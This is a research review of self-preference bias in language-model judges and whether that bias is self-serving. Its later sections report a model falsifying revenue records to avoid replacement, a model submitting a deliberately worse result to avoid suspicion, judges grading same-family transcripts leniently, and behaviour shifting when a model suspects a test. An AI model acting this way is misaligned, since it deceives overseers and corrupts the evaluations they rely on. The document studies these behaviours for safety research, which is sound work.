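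On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly favoured themselves, with averages between 87% and 98%. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o through the programming interface, which lets software query a model directly, the preference disappeared, with averages of 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini.

Lehr and colleagues suspected that the model could not correctly identify itself. On the website, a hidden instruction reportedly begins "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", but the programming interface adds no such line. When the researchers used this interface to ask GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0.

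They then added the line themselves, sometimes with the true identity and sometimes with a false one. The table shows how much each model favoured its real name.

| Model and rival name | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

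A single sentence restored GPT-4o's preference, and a false version of that sentence reversed it almost completely. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, as its preference shifted only partly when it was told that it was ChatGPT. In a variant of the task with pronouns, Gemini also did not fully adopt the new name after the same false sentence. It still paired "Gemini" with words such as "me" and "mine", and "GPT" with words such as "they", 44% of the time. This partial shift in both preference and identification supports the claim that the preference depends on the identification.

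The effect sizes are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4o already strongly favored one name or the other in most replies when it had no identity. The average was near 50%, but the standard deviation was 0.46 to 0.48, close to the maximum of about 0.5. Most replies therefore gave one name nearly all the pleasant words and the other nearly all the unpleasant ones, and each name was favored about half the time. The task pushes a model to favor one name, and the prompt asks it not to answer randomly, so the identity line only has to settle which name it favors.

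### Ruling out simpler explanations

Several further experiments tested simpler explanations than identification. A name might have attracted pleasant words just because it appeared in the prompt, so Lehr and colleagues tried "You are not ChatGPT", which also mentions the name. If exposure were enough, this line should have favoured GPT as much as the original did, but it favoured GPT less and often increased the preference for the other model.

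They also invented a model called Kingo and a company, Ramp AI, that supposedly made it. Models told they were Kingo favoured Kingo, and favoured Ramp AI over real companies. Neither name could have had a reputation beforehand, so identity alone can be enough to produce the preference.

Another possibility is that the prompt seems to call for a ChatGPT that likes itself, and the model plays that role. To test this, the researchers added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased. Gemini's preference stayed the same and GPT-4o's fell only slightly, so they concluded that the models were not just playing a role. This inference is weak because the model still had to put one of two names after "terrible" and "agony", which leaves no obviously neutral reply, and because a model can play ChatGPT while trying to follow an instruction to be fair. The Kingo result also fits role-play quite well, since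 a model can only know from the prompt that it is Kingo.

The better evidence against role-play comes from a version of the test that assigned the models no identity. When the choice was between words such as "me" and "not me", both models paired "me" with the pleasant words. They might have picked up this association from human writing, in which people often describe themselves favourably, so the result doesn't show what produces the association or whether it amounts to a motive.

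### Job candidates and technology proposals

Pairing words is very different from grading work, so Lehr and colleagues also asked for ratings on seven-point scales. In one scenario, a marketing firm wanted an opinion on a job candidate who admired one AI model and dismissed another. In the others, a software firm was considering a security product and a hospital was considering a medical chatbot, each powered by one model rather than its rival. The table gives GPT-4o's average ratings when the rival was Gemini. A higher rating for the chatbot means GPT-4o judged it safer.

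| What GPT-4o rated | Told it was ChatGPT: GPT version | Told it was ChatGPT: Gemini version | Told it was Gemini: GPT version | Told it was Gemini: Gemini version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate who praised the model | 5.17 | 4.98 | 5.05 | 5.12 |
| Security software | 5.74 | 5.62 | 5.60 | 5.88 |
| Medical chatbot | 4.77 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 5.12 |

In each row, the preferred option changes with the assigned identity. The largest shift is for the chatbot, where a 0.15-point lead for the GPT version became a 0.55-point lead for the Gemini version. Across all scenarios and rivals, the models rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly higher in 20 of 24 tests.

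Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent. Even under its true identity, it rated a medical chatbot powered by Claude as safer than one powered by Gemini (4.10 against 3.96). When it was told that it was Claude, it favoured the Claude chatbot more, as expected, and the gap grew from 0.14 to 0.38 points.

Lehr and colleagues describe many of these effects as statistically large, which they are because the models' ratings varied so little. The job candidate's gain of 0.18 points is large by that standard, but an employer would hardly notice it on one application. It could matter if a firm ranked hundreds of similar candidates by score. The researchers also calculated that a rating of the matching option would beat a rating of the other one 65.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. With the added instruction to be neutral, the figure was 64.9%.

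These experiments show that an assigned identity can bias a model's evaluations of names, companies and products. None of them had a model judge text it had written, so they don't show whether a judge would favor its own summary when GPT and Gemini are never mentioned.

### The reputation of a name

Labeling texts with real model names adds another influence, which can raise or lower a judge's preference for its own text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten blog posts of about 200 words, using the same ten titles. The models then voted for the best post on each title without labels, with true labels, and with two arrangements of false labels. The table shows the share of votes that two of the judges gave to their own posts.

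| Judge | No label | Labelled "Gemini" | Labelled "Claude" | Labelled "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 18% | 60% | 54% |

Gemini stopped preferring its own posts when they were labelled with its name, but preferred them again when they were labelled with Claude's. Self-preference would produce the opposite pattern. The result suggests that all three judges, including Gemini, associated the name "Gemini" with lower quality. The preference for Claude's name fits Bai and colleagues' earlier finding that models associate good writing with the GPT and Claude families.

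When posts carried true author labels, Claude's share of votes for its own posts rose by 13 points, and ChatGPT's share of votes for Claude's posts rose by 11. Saraf and colleagues conclude from Claude's increase that it showed the strongest self-preference under true labels. But if ChatGPT's increase measures the effect of Claude's name on a judge other than Claude, only about 2 of Claude's 13 points can be attributed to self-preference.

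They also report that, under one set of false labels, judges consistently favoured outputs they believed to be their own. But the votes they cite are Gemini's for posts labelled "Claude" and Claude's for posts labelled "ChatGPT", so both judges were voting for posts labelled as a rival's. These figures support a reputation effect much better than they support self-preference.

The experiment used only 30 posts, and the votes exaggerate small differences because a judge had to name one winner. When the judges scored coherence, informativeness and conciseness separately, labels changed the scores by at most 12 percentage points, compared with up to 50 for the votes. Informativeness scores changed most, and conciseness scores hardly changed.

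Lehr and colleagues also repeated the word-pairing task with the names of chief executives. GPT-4o associated Google's Sundar Pichai with pleasant words more than OpenAI's Sam Altman, whichever identity it was given, although telling it that it was ChatGPT raised Altman's score from 9% to 38%. A judge's verdict on a named author can therefore reflect both the author's reputation and the judge's identity. Researchers can estimate the effect of identity only by comparing how judges with different identities respond to the same name.

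Reputation may also affect scores when a label doesn't name a model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* cites a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges gave the most credit to work labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, and the least to work of unknown origin. The phrase "another language model" could therefore lower a score partly because of how judges regard language models in general. Adding a label such as "a human writer" to the story experiment would show whether judges penalise all outsiders or mainly other models.

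### When the conversation implies authorship

A chat model can also infer who wrote a text from where it appears in the conversation. Conversations alternate between the user's messages and the model's replies, so text in an earlier reply looks like the model's own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) used this to test whether models rate their own code more generously when the conversation presents it as theirs.

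A model wrote a patch, a small change to a program meant to fix a reported bug, and the project's tests determined whether it worked. The model then rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. In the baseline condition, the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, described only as a proposed patch. In a second condition, the same patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user asked the model to rate it. In a third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

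Ratings tended to be higher when the conversation implied that the model had written the patch, and the increase was larger for patches that failed the tests than for those that passed. GPT-5 therefore became worse at distinguishing working patches from faulty ones. When it rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen working patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. The figure fell to 92% when the patches appeared as its previous reply, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply.

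GPT-5's ability to judge its patches in a fresh conversation makes repeated mistakes an unlikely explanation for the drop. If GPT-5 had misread a problem in the same way each time, it should have overrated the faulty patch in both settings. (The 99% concerns only the order of the ratings, so GPT-5 could still have rated all its own patches too high.)

The position of the text in the conversation was not enough by itself to bias the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it separated good from bad equally well whether they appeared in the user's message or in its own previous reply. Comparisons among other models showed a similar pattern, with the largest effects where the judge really had written the code. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognise their own answers. A judge might also find it implausible that it had written a patch in another model's style,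 and so disregard where the patch appeared.

This differs from the story experiment, where a false self-label had as much effect as a true one. The story selections contained none of the judge's own wording, so a judge had little reason to doubt the label, whereas code contains more evidence of who wrote it.

Telling the judge outright who wrote the text had much less effect in this study. Khullar and colleagues presented patches with security flaws in a fresh conversation and changed only one sentence, which attributed the patch to the judge, to another model or to nobody. The average risk ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, and the researchers conclude that explicit labels do not reliably produce the bias.

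This effect is closer in size to the strong label effect on story selections than the two studies' conclusions suggest. A gap of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 covers about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 covers 5%. Khullar and colleagues considered half a point small because implied authorship had changed the ratings much more. The tasks also differ, and judges may have firmer grounds for rating a security flaw than for rating the originality of a story that nobody has written.

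The 2026 revision experiment found no sign of self-preference when models reviewed edits to their own drafts in the same conversation. One reason may be the small sample, and another may be that a proposed edit draws attention to the draft's flaws.

### From labelled to unlabelled judging

Most judges receive text without a label. For the label experiments to explain what such a judge does, it would have to work out which text is its own and then respond to that conclusion as it responds to a label. The size of the resulting bias would be roughly

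unlabelled gap = (h − f) × L

where h is the share of its own texts that the judge treats as its own, f is the share of other texts that it wrongly treats as its own, and L is the difference that the label makes. Suppose a judge treats 55% of its own texts and 25% of other texts as its own. With a label effect of 0.43 points, the unlabelled gap would be 0.13. If the judge can't tell the texts apart at all, the gap is zero, however strongly it responds to labels.

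The story experiment fits this account. For the eight judges that passed the check on their ratings, the label effect was 0.47 points and the unlabelled gap was at most about 0.06. By the formula, h and f could then differ by at most about 13 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the judges couldn't recognise their own selections, but didn't ask the judges to try.

The matched pairs also test whether the judges favoured their own selections when there were no labels. If a judge had recognised its own selections and added 0.4 points to them, then in a pair it scored equally at 4.7, its own selection would have merited 4.3 and the other model's 4.7. Once both carried the same label, its own selection should have scored about 0.4 points lower than the other. The averages differed by at most 0.02. If the labels replaced whatever the judges had inferred about who wrote the text, the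 unlabelled scores contained little or no such bonus.

Summaries contain more clues about who wrote them than lists of borrowed sentences do, and the 2024 evidence on summaries is mixed. On XSUM, the correct label raised GPT-4's preference for its own summary by only about 0.02, while the false label lowered it by almost 0.39. We would expect this if GPT-4 already treated the unlabelled summary as its own, because a correct label would then add no information. GPT-3.5 showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

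On CNN/DailyMail, however, GPT-4 still had a preference of 0.89 for its own summaries when the labels attributed them to someone else. Unless it ignored the labels or treated them as false, this preference can't have come from identifying the summaries as its own. GPT-4 also recognised its summaries more accurately on this dataset than on XSUM (0.75 against 0.67), yet the labels affected its preference less. A strong preference measured without labels can therefore come mostly from the text, even in a judge that responds to labels on other datasets.

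A judge whose scores don't change with the author label could still be biased, because it could reward familiar wording or accept its own mistakes as correct.

Results from labelled text apply more directly when the judge knows who wrote the text. A leaderboard that shows model names to its judge risks the reputation effects that Saraf and colleagues found, and a model that reviews its own draft in the same conversation is close to the conditions Khullar and colleagues tested. For judges that receive anonymous text in a new conversation, a direct test would measure how well they recognise their own writing, how much labels change their judgments, and how biased they are without labels, using the same judges and texts throughout. If beliefs about authorship cause the bias, the judges with the largest product of recognition and label effect should also be the most biased without labels.

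## What would make the error self-serving

A judge might raise a text's score because it believes it wrote the text, yet have nothing to gain from the higher score. An error is motivated when the judge makes it because the conclusion serves one of the judge's goals. Many errors favour whoever makes them without being motivated.

A butcher's scale with a worn spring reads 50 grams too heavy. The butcher profits from the error when he sells meat, but his profit doesn't cause it, and he would lose money if he used the scale to buy meat. Another butcher grew up hearing that his family's sausages were the best in town, and he overrates anything with the family name on it, even at a tasting where he has nothing to sell. A third, dishonest butcher has a working scale but rounds the weight up when he sells and down when he buys. Only his error is motivated, because only his changes direction with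 his interest.

A judge's error is self-serving if the judge steers towards some outcome and raises or lowers the score to bring that outcome about. It doesn't need to feel anything to do this. Such a judge would change its verdict when the verdict stopped serving it, even if the text and its label stayed the same. By contrast, a judge that repeats its own mistake when marking gives its answer a better mark than it deserves, but would do the same if a good mark harmed it. A judge that has learned to associate "mine" with "good" is also not self-serving in this sense, because it responds to the label and not to what the score brings about.

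### The same dispute about people

People tend to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure, and psychologists usually explained this as a way to protect self-esteem. Dale Miller and Michael Ross (1975), in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality*, reviewed the evidence and found some support for the credit-taking but very little for the blame-shifting. They also argued that credit-taking can be explained without this motive. People mostly expect to succeed, and they naturally attribute expected results to their own efforts and look for outside causes when a result surprises them. For example, a student who fails an exam after passing nine others may reasonably suspect that something was wrong with the exam.

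The same argument applies to a judge that can identify its own answer. Suppose it has learned that its answer is the right one in 80% of pairs, and the evidence in one pair is twice as likely if the other answer is right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its own answer is right is still (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2), or 0.67, so the judge votes for its own answer. If that answer is wrong, a researcher will record illegitimate self-preference, although the judge only took its track record into account.

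People can also come to like something without that liking serving a goal. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces, each between 0 and 25 times. People tended to rate items more favourably when they had seen them more often, though they gained nothing by it. A judge that gives higher marks to wording because it is familiar would be making the same kind of error.

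In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from the goal of reaching a particular one, and argued that both influence reasoning by affecting which memories people search and which rules they apply. People can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that looks reasonable to them. In one experiment she described, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine doubted the article more than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the risk was presented as serious. The men presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine, so the women's doubts depended on how much they had to lose.

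Few experiments cleanly separate motive from cognition. Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi (1982), in *Attribution Bias*, argued that existing research could not show which was responsible, because the theories on each side were loose enough to explain the other side's best results. If people take more credit for tasks they care about, one theorist can cite self-esteem and another can say that people expect to do well at such tasks. The same problem arises with language models. A result is evidence of a motive only if the rival explanations predict a different result.

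### Four conditions

For self-preference to count as motivated, four things should hold:

- The judge favours its own text by more than the text's merit and the difficulty of judging it explain.
- The favouring depends on the judge taking the text as its own.
- The favouring serves something the judge pursues.
- The favouring varies with what is at stake for the judge, or with the reward for accuracy.

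There is evidence that judges favor their own outputs more than merit and difficulty explain. On average, about a tenth of the bias Roytburg and colleagues measured remains after their control, and much more remains in some strong judges. But the control measures only the size of this excess, not its cause. Repeated mistakes, familiar wording and a preference for one's own style could each produce it, so an argument about motive can start from the excess but needs further evidence.

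### Developers' tests with names attached

The label and identity experiments support the claim that favouring can depend on the judge taking something to be its own. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports two similar tests of Claude models. In one, a Claude model received benchmark scores for several leading models and had to say which was best. In the other, it chose its favourite from a group of poems, each attributed to a different model.

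The researchers rotated the names so that the same poem appeared under different authors, and ran controls with code names in place of the real ones. They measured how much more often Claude chose an option when it was labeled as Claude's own. If Claude picked a poem 25% of the time under a code name and 40% under its own name, the bias would be 15 percentage points.

All four Claude models chose poems more often when the poems carried their own name, though Sonnet 4.5 did so least. On benchmark scores, Sonnet 4 was much more likely to choose itself and Sonnet 4.5 slightly more likely, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were biased against themselves. This contrast fits poorly with the idea that these models generally aim to promote themselves. Kunda's account predicts less self-favouring on benchmark scores, because a biased choice is harder to justify there than with poems. But firm evidence should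 shrink the bias towards zero, not reverse it. The two Opus models may instead have learned to be modest when someone compares products, a habit that poems don't trigger.

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with an automated tool of the same name. One model reads a description of a behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, plays the user, and then scores the replies. For the four Claude models, they generated three sets of 50 scenarios each and found the same ranking from most to least biased. They also tested 16 models from several developers, with three sets of 100 single-question scenarios per model. In a typical scenario, the tested model sees several research abstracts of equal quality, one of them supposedly its own, and must choose the best. A reply counts as biased if it scores at least 7 out of 10 for self-preference.

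These rates are harder to interpret than the system card's because the tool doesn't subtract a control. An unbiased model choosing among four equally good abstracts will pick its own a quarter of the time, and the scorer may count some of those choices as bias. The scorer must also be able to identify the model it is scoring, and the scorer was Claude Opus 4.1, one of the four Claude models compared. However, its scores correlated well with human scores (0.86) on 40 transcripts of various behaviours. The ranking of the four Claude models changed considerably with how much reasoning the evaluator did, although Sonnet 4.5 ranked least biased in nearly every setting.

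Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test that is closer to ordinary grading. The company often uses Claude to review transcripts of other Claude models at work, and it was concerned that a reviewer might be lenient with them, intentionally or by accident. It had each judge rate how safely a model had behaved in a set of invented transcripts, some of which contained serious misconduct, such as a model giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributed the transcripts either to Claude or to another frontier model, but a weaker Claude model of the Haiku class had produced them all. That model was not among the judges, so no judge was rating its own work.

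| Judge | Extra leniency when it believed the transcript was Claude's (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, larger with a reminder that the judge is Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four versions of the test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, not reliably different from zero |

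The effect of the reminder is better evidence of a self-serving error than the leniency itself. The leniency may only reflect Claude's reputation for safe behaviour, since a judge that knows this reputation would give an unclear transcript the benefit of the doubt. But reminding the judge that it is Claude too shouldn't improve that reputation. The reminder repeats the name, which might make the reputation more prominent, so it would help to also test a line that mentions Claude but says the judge is not Claude, as Lehr and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

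*The Quiet Bundling* found that neither Claude nor Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave meaningfully higher grades to code attributed to its own company. The two agents graded 25 Python snippets of varying quality, each randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Together with the tiny effects in the larger Claude models, this result suggests that only some models favour their own name, and only on some tasks, and that training can reduce or remove the bias.

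When an authorship label changes a verdict, a self-serving motive is only one possible explanation. The judge may have learned that its work is usually good, or it may have learned to associate "mine" with "good". It may also be using the label as a shortcut instead of fully evaluating the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* cites a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues in which judges did this, paying more attention to the label than to the text.

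### Whether the judge is after anything

The Sonnet 4.5 card defines self-preference as *knowingly* choosing an option that favours oneself, and Gupta and colleagues use nearly the same wording. Knowledge is a weaker requirement than motive. A model that picks a poem with its own name visible above it chooses knowingly, whatever its reason. To show a motive, researchers would need evidence of a goal that the choice serves.

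One interest the error might serve is the model's own continued operation. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes described itself as valuing continuity and autonomy, but very consistently kept such preferences from influencing its actions when they were not under discussion. A model's description of its values may also be something it learned to say, so its behavior when its continued operation is at risk is better evidence.

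The same system card describes 100 invented workplace scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, a company will replace the model with a rival system unless quarterly revenue reaches $12 million. Recorded revenue is $11.8 million, and the model can falsify the records. Across all 100, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% and Sonnet 4.5 in none.

Sonnet 4.5's clean record is less convincing because the model had trained on very similar scenarios and, in more than 80% of cases, remarked that it was probably being tested. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals related to that suspicion, the model misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten randomly chosen signals had no such effect. So these models do sometimes take actions that would benefit them, but the scenarios also cover other kinds of misbehavior, and none involves grading. With its suspicion suppressed,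 Sonnet 4.5 mostly complied with harmful instructions or went along with a leading scenario when it misbehaved, and it seldom pursued an aim of its own.

Models can promote themselves without being told to. To test their tool, Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to show ten odd behaviours and compared each instructed model with an ordinary copy. The tool could tell the two apart for nine of the ten behaviours. It failed on self-promotion because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. A self-serving model would behave this way, but so would a model whose training text contained a lot of favourable writing about its developer's products.

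### What judges write about their own choices

A judge's written reasoning might reveal a goal. When Gupta and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason, its self-preference fell, with the largest drop between the medium and high settings. The model more often wrote that it had a conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than spreading its choices more evenly.

This shows that the judge could represent an option as its own and treat that as a reason for caution. It is weaker evidence that the judge had an interest in the outcome. A model can learn from human writing that people should withdraw from judging their own work, and follow that rule even if it has no such interest. Refusal also hides what the judge would have chosen, so the lower rate doesn't show that its preference had weakened.

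In one reply to the word-pairing task, Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o had matched every pleasant word with "GPT" and every unpleasant one with "Gemini". Here it gave a different kind of explanation, an appeal to reputation. It introduced the list by saying that the pairings reflected tone, connotation and how people generally perceive the two brands. A person who favoured their own side would probably offer an equally impersonal reason because, as Kunda's account implies, people with a motive need a justification that doesn't mention it. Verdicts that discuss only quality are therefore weak evidence against a motive.

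A model's written reasoning sometimes includes its purpose. During a research task, Claude Mythos Preview found the correct answers to a test and used them to build unfairly accurate models. It could have submitted one with almost no error, but according to Anthropic, it reasoned that a near-perfect result would look suspicious and submitted a worse one, with an error of 0.89. The reasoning includes an outcome to avoid, and the choice follows from it. A judge that wrote "a low score could get this model retrained" and then raised the score would provide comparable evidence of its purpose. Anthropic cautions that such reasoning may not include everything relevant to the model's behaviour.

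### Experiments that change the stakes

The most direct test keeps the text, the label and the judge the same and changes only what a high score would bring about. Researchers could tell a judge that nothing depends on its scores, that a high score for its own text would keep it in service, or that a high score would lead to its replacement. (The last of these might be plausible if the developer had supposedly decided to retire any model that writes too well on a dangerous subject.)

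The table shows what each explanation predicts if the judge can't recognise its own text without a label. The figures are invented, and each one is the extra score the judge gives its own text over an equally good text by another model.

| Explanation | No label, nothing at stake | Own label, nothing at stake | Own label, high score helps the judge | Own label, high score harms the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
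| Familiar wording or repeated mistakes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Association of "mine" with "good" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Motive only | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Association and a weaker motive | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The last column matters most because only a judge that responds to the outcome should lower the score it gives itself when a high score would harm it. If a judge just became more generous whenever the stakes were high, its bias would grow in both high-stakes versions.

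The experiments that found label effects mostly hold the stakes constant and change only the stated author or judge.

The scenarios that Lehr and colleagues used differ in what the judge might gain. A hospital that follows a favourable opinion deploys the model, but hiring a marketing manager who admires the model does not lead to any deployment. The scenarios can be compared by adding two leads, that of the model's own option when it has its true identity and that of the rival's option when it has the rival's identity. Averaged over GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with two rivals each, the total is 0.23 points for the job candidate, 0.28 for the security software and 0.41 for the medical chatbot.

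A model that wanted to be deployed would produce this order, but so would one that only believed "my model is good", because the underlying model affects a chatbot's quality far more than the model's admirers affect a marketing department's. The order is also unreliable, since it holds for GPT-4o against both rivals and for Gemini against neither.

*Value leakage* does vary what depends on the model's answer, though it tests numerical estimates, not judgements of the model's own text. A user asks a model for its most accurate estimate of some quantity and mentions that a donation to a good or a bad cause depends on whether the estimate passes a threshold. Claude models' estimates shift depending on which cause would benefit. A judgement that should rest only on evidence therefore changes with its consequences, which is the pattern a motivated error requires.

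A commenter objected that the user had in effect told the model which answer they wanted. One of the researchers agreed this was a reasonable hypothesis, but pointed out that the user had also asked for accuracy. In another version, where the estimate decided whether the user or a friend chose the charity, Claude models were still biased, though less than with the good and bad causes. Some of the effect may therefore come from pleasing the user. To test whether a judge favors its own interests, researchers would have to set the user's interest against the judge's, for example with a user who hopes to find a reason to replace the model.

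Rewarding accuracy is a less decisive test. If the reward made a judge's bias disappear, it may have outweighed a motive to look good, or it may have led the judge to read the texts more carefully instead of relying on the label. A bias that persisted would be just as ambiguous, because trying harder doesn't correct a mistake that the judge can't see. Lehr and colleagues tried instructions to be neutral, which barely reduced the bias, but that test has the same limitation.

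Any of these experiments might also look like a test to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said so in most of the workplace scenarios, and Gupta and colleagues found that it showed less self-preference in conversations where it seemed aware it was being evaluated. A judge could easily suspect a test if the prompt announces that its next score will decide its future. If it then graded fairly, it might have no self-serving motive, or it might not have believed the prompt. Researchers could reduce this problem by mentioning the consequences in passing, in documents the judge has to read for another reason.

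### Two hard cases

A judge might favour its own text only when a label identifies the text as its own, and do so when nothing depends on the score. The judges in the story experiment come close to this. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* controlled for quality and found that the eight judges that discriminated best between selections rated their own unlabelled work 0.13 points lower on originality than other models' work. Yet the label "your own selection" raised originality scores.

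A judge that favours text it takes to be its own meets one condition for a self-serving error, but this doesn't show that it has a motive. A learned association would produce the same behaviour, as would a belief that its work is usually good. For people, thinking well of oneself may be a goal in its own right, which would always give them something at stake, but the claim that a judge has this goal needs separate evidence. Without that evidence, saying that the judge "protects its self-image" only redescribes its high scores for its own work.

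Researchers could get that evidence by telling the judge, before it scores anything, that most of its recent answers were wrong. A judge that relies on its record should then favour itself less. In the earlier example, if the share of its answers it believes to be right falls from 80% to 40%, the probability that its own answer is right in that pair falls from 0.67 to 0.25, and it votes for the other one. A judge that protects its self-image should resist the news or defend its new answer more strongly. If the bias comes from a fixed association, it should change little.

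When a judge favours its own unlabelled text only if a high score benefits it, it is much more natural to read the bias as self-serving. But high stakes may also lead the judge to solve the problem again before voting, instead of relying on a quick impression. If it then repeats its original mistake, it will favour its own wrong answer more often when the stakes are high, even though it never considered who would benefit. Making a high score harm the judge would separate the two explanations, because a judge that only repeats its mistake would still favour its own answer.

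Researchers should also make the benefit depend on high scores for someone else's text. If a judge will stay in service when a rival's answers score well, and it starts to overrate them, its error is clearly self-serving. But it isn't self-preference, because the judge is favouring another author. If the judge responds to the benefit only when the text is its own, it must be able to recognise its own text without a label. Taking the text as its own is therefore part of what makes a judge's self-preference motivated, though other errors can be motivated without it.

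### The case for a motive

The evidence for a motive comes mostly from how the favouring changes with the identity a model is given. When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it gave OpenAI rather than Google the favourable pairing 98% of the time, compared with 10% when they told it that it was Gemini. Similar assignments changed its ratings of software and job candidates, and models from four other families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral) showed the same basic pattern in the word task. If an employee praised one company, then moved to a competitor and immediately began praising its products, staff and owners instead, most people would suspect self-interest. Lehr and colleagues don't claim that the models have agency, but they suggest that a bias towards "me" could carry over into systems that pursue goals and incline them towards their own continued operation.

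An association could also follow the identity a model is given. If a model links "me" with "good", and a sentence in the prompt links "me" with "Gemini", then the model may come to link both Gemini and Google with "good". This process doesn't depend on what the model would gain. An association also needn't control decisions. Lehr and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4o strongly linked men with male-dominated jobs in the word task, but did not systematically favour men when selecting candidates for those jobs. A general goal of self-promotion also doesn't fit well with the results for the Opus models, which marked themselves down on benchmarks.

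### The case against a motive

A model may favour itself without wanting anything, because it has learned from human writing to associate the first person with praise. It may instead be playing a character, since a character called ChatGPT would most predictably think well of ChatGPT. Either account explains why a single sentence can reverse the preference and why models favour themselves even when nothing is at stake.

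However, a motive can be learned. People acquire many of their goals from others, and those still count as goals. Role-play can also involve motivated reasoning, because a part can include aims. Lehr and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dash and colleagues that reports human-like motivated reasoning in models with an assigned persona. A judge that plays a self-interested character, and raises its own score whenever the character would gain, gives the same verdicts as a judge that has that goal itself, so a developer who relies on those verdicts has the same problem in both cases.

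Role-play also risks explaining too much. A judge that ignores the stakes can be described as playing a fair judge, and one that responds to them as playing a selfish one. Tetlock and Levi complained about this kind of looseness. Researchers could test the account by changing the part the judge plays. They could describe it as a scrupulous referee that doesn't mind being replaced, and then vary the stakes. If the stakes stopped mattering, the motive would belong to the character in the prompt. If they still mattered across many different characters, it would be more accurate to attribute the goal to the model.

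### Whether "both" is an answer

Self-preference could be both cognitive and motivated, because on Kunda's account a motive works by changing which evidence a person looks for and how they weigh it. A judge that wanted its own answer to score well might look harder for faults in the rival's answer. It could find real faults through ordinary reading, but it wouldn't have searched as hard if the rival's answer had been its own.

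"Both" could also mean that one bias has two parts, one that stays the same and one that depends on the outcome. The stakes experiment would give an estimate of each:

fixed part = (bias when a high score helps + bias when it harms) / 2

motivated part = (bias when a high score helps − bias when it harms) / 2

The values in the last row of the table, 0.6 and 0.2, give a fixed part of 0.4 and a motivated part of 0.2. This calculation assumes that the judge responds equally strongly to help and to harm. If so, the bias in the version with nothing at stake should equal the fixed part, as it does in the table. If that bias were 0.2 instead, the judge would be responding to the prospect of help but not to the threat of harm, and the split into 0.4 and 0.2 would be wrong.

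## What reduces the bias, and what that shows about its cause

Each remedy for self-preference bias changes something different about how a judge works, so whether it works is evidence about the cause. Most remedies tested so far don't change what the judge stands to gain or lose, so they test explanations other than motive. For example, replacing words with synonyms made judges somewhat less likely to choose their own wrong answers. This fits both the explanation that judges favor text they recognize as their own and the explanation that they favor familiar wording.

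### Panels of judges

In 2024, *Replacing Judges with Juries* proposed using a panel of several models instead of a single judge. If each judge favours only its own text, the others should outvote it, but the panel will still be biased if its members share the tastes or errors behind the bias. Pombal and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that panels are more accurate and less biased than single judges, but some bias remained in their own 2026 test.

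The panel consisted of the largest model from each of five families and decided by majority vote. The table gives the self-preference ratio for each member's outputs, where 1 means no special leniency.

| Panel member | Code, judging alone | Code, panel | Instructions, judging alone | Instructions, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
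| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On code, the panel significantly reduced the ratio for every member except Qwen. On instructions, none of the changes was significant.

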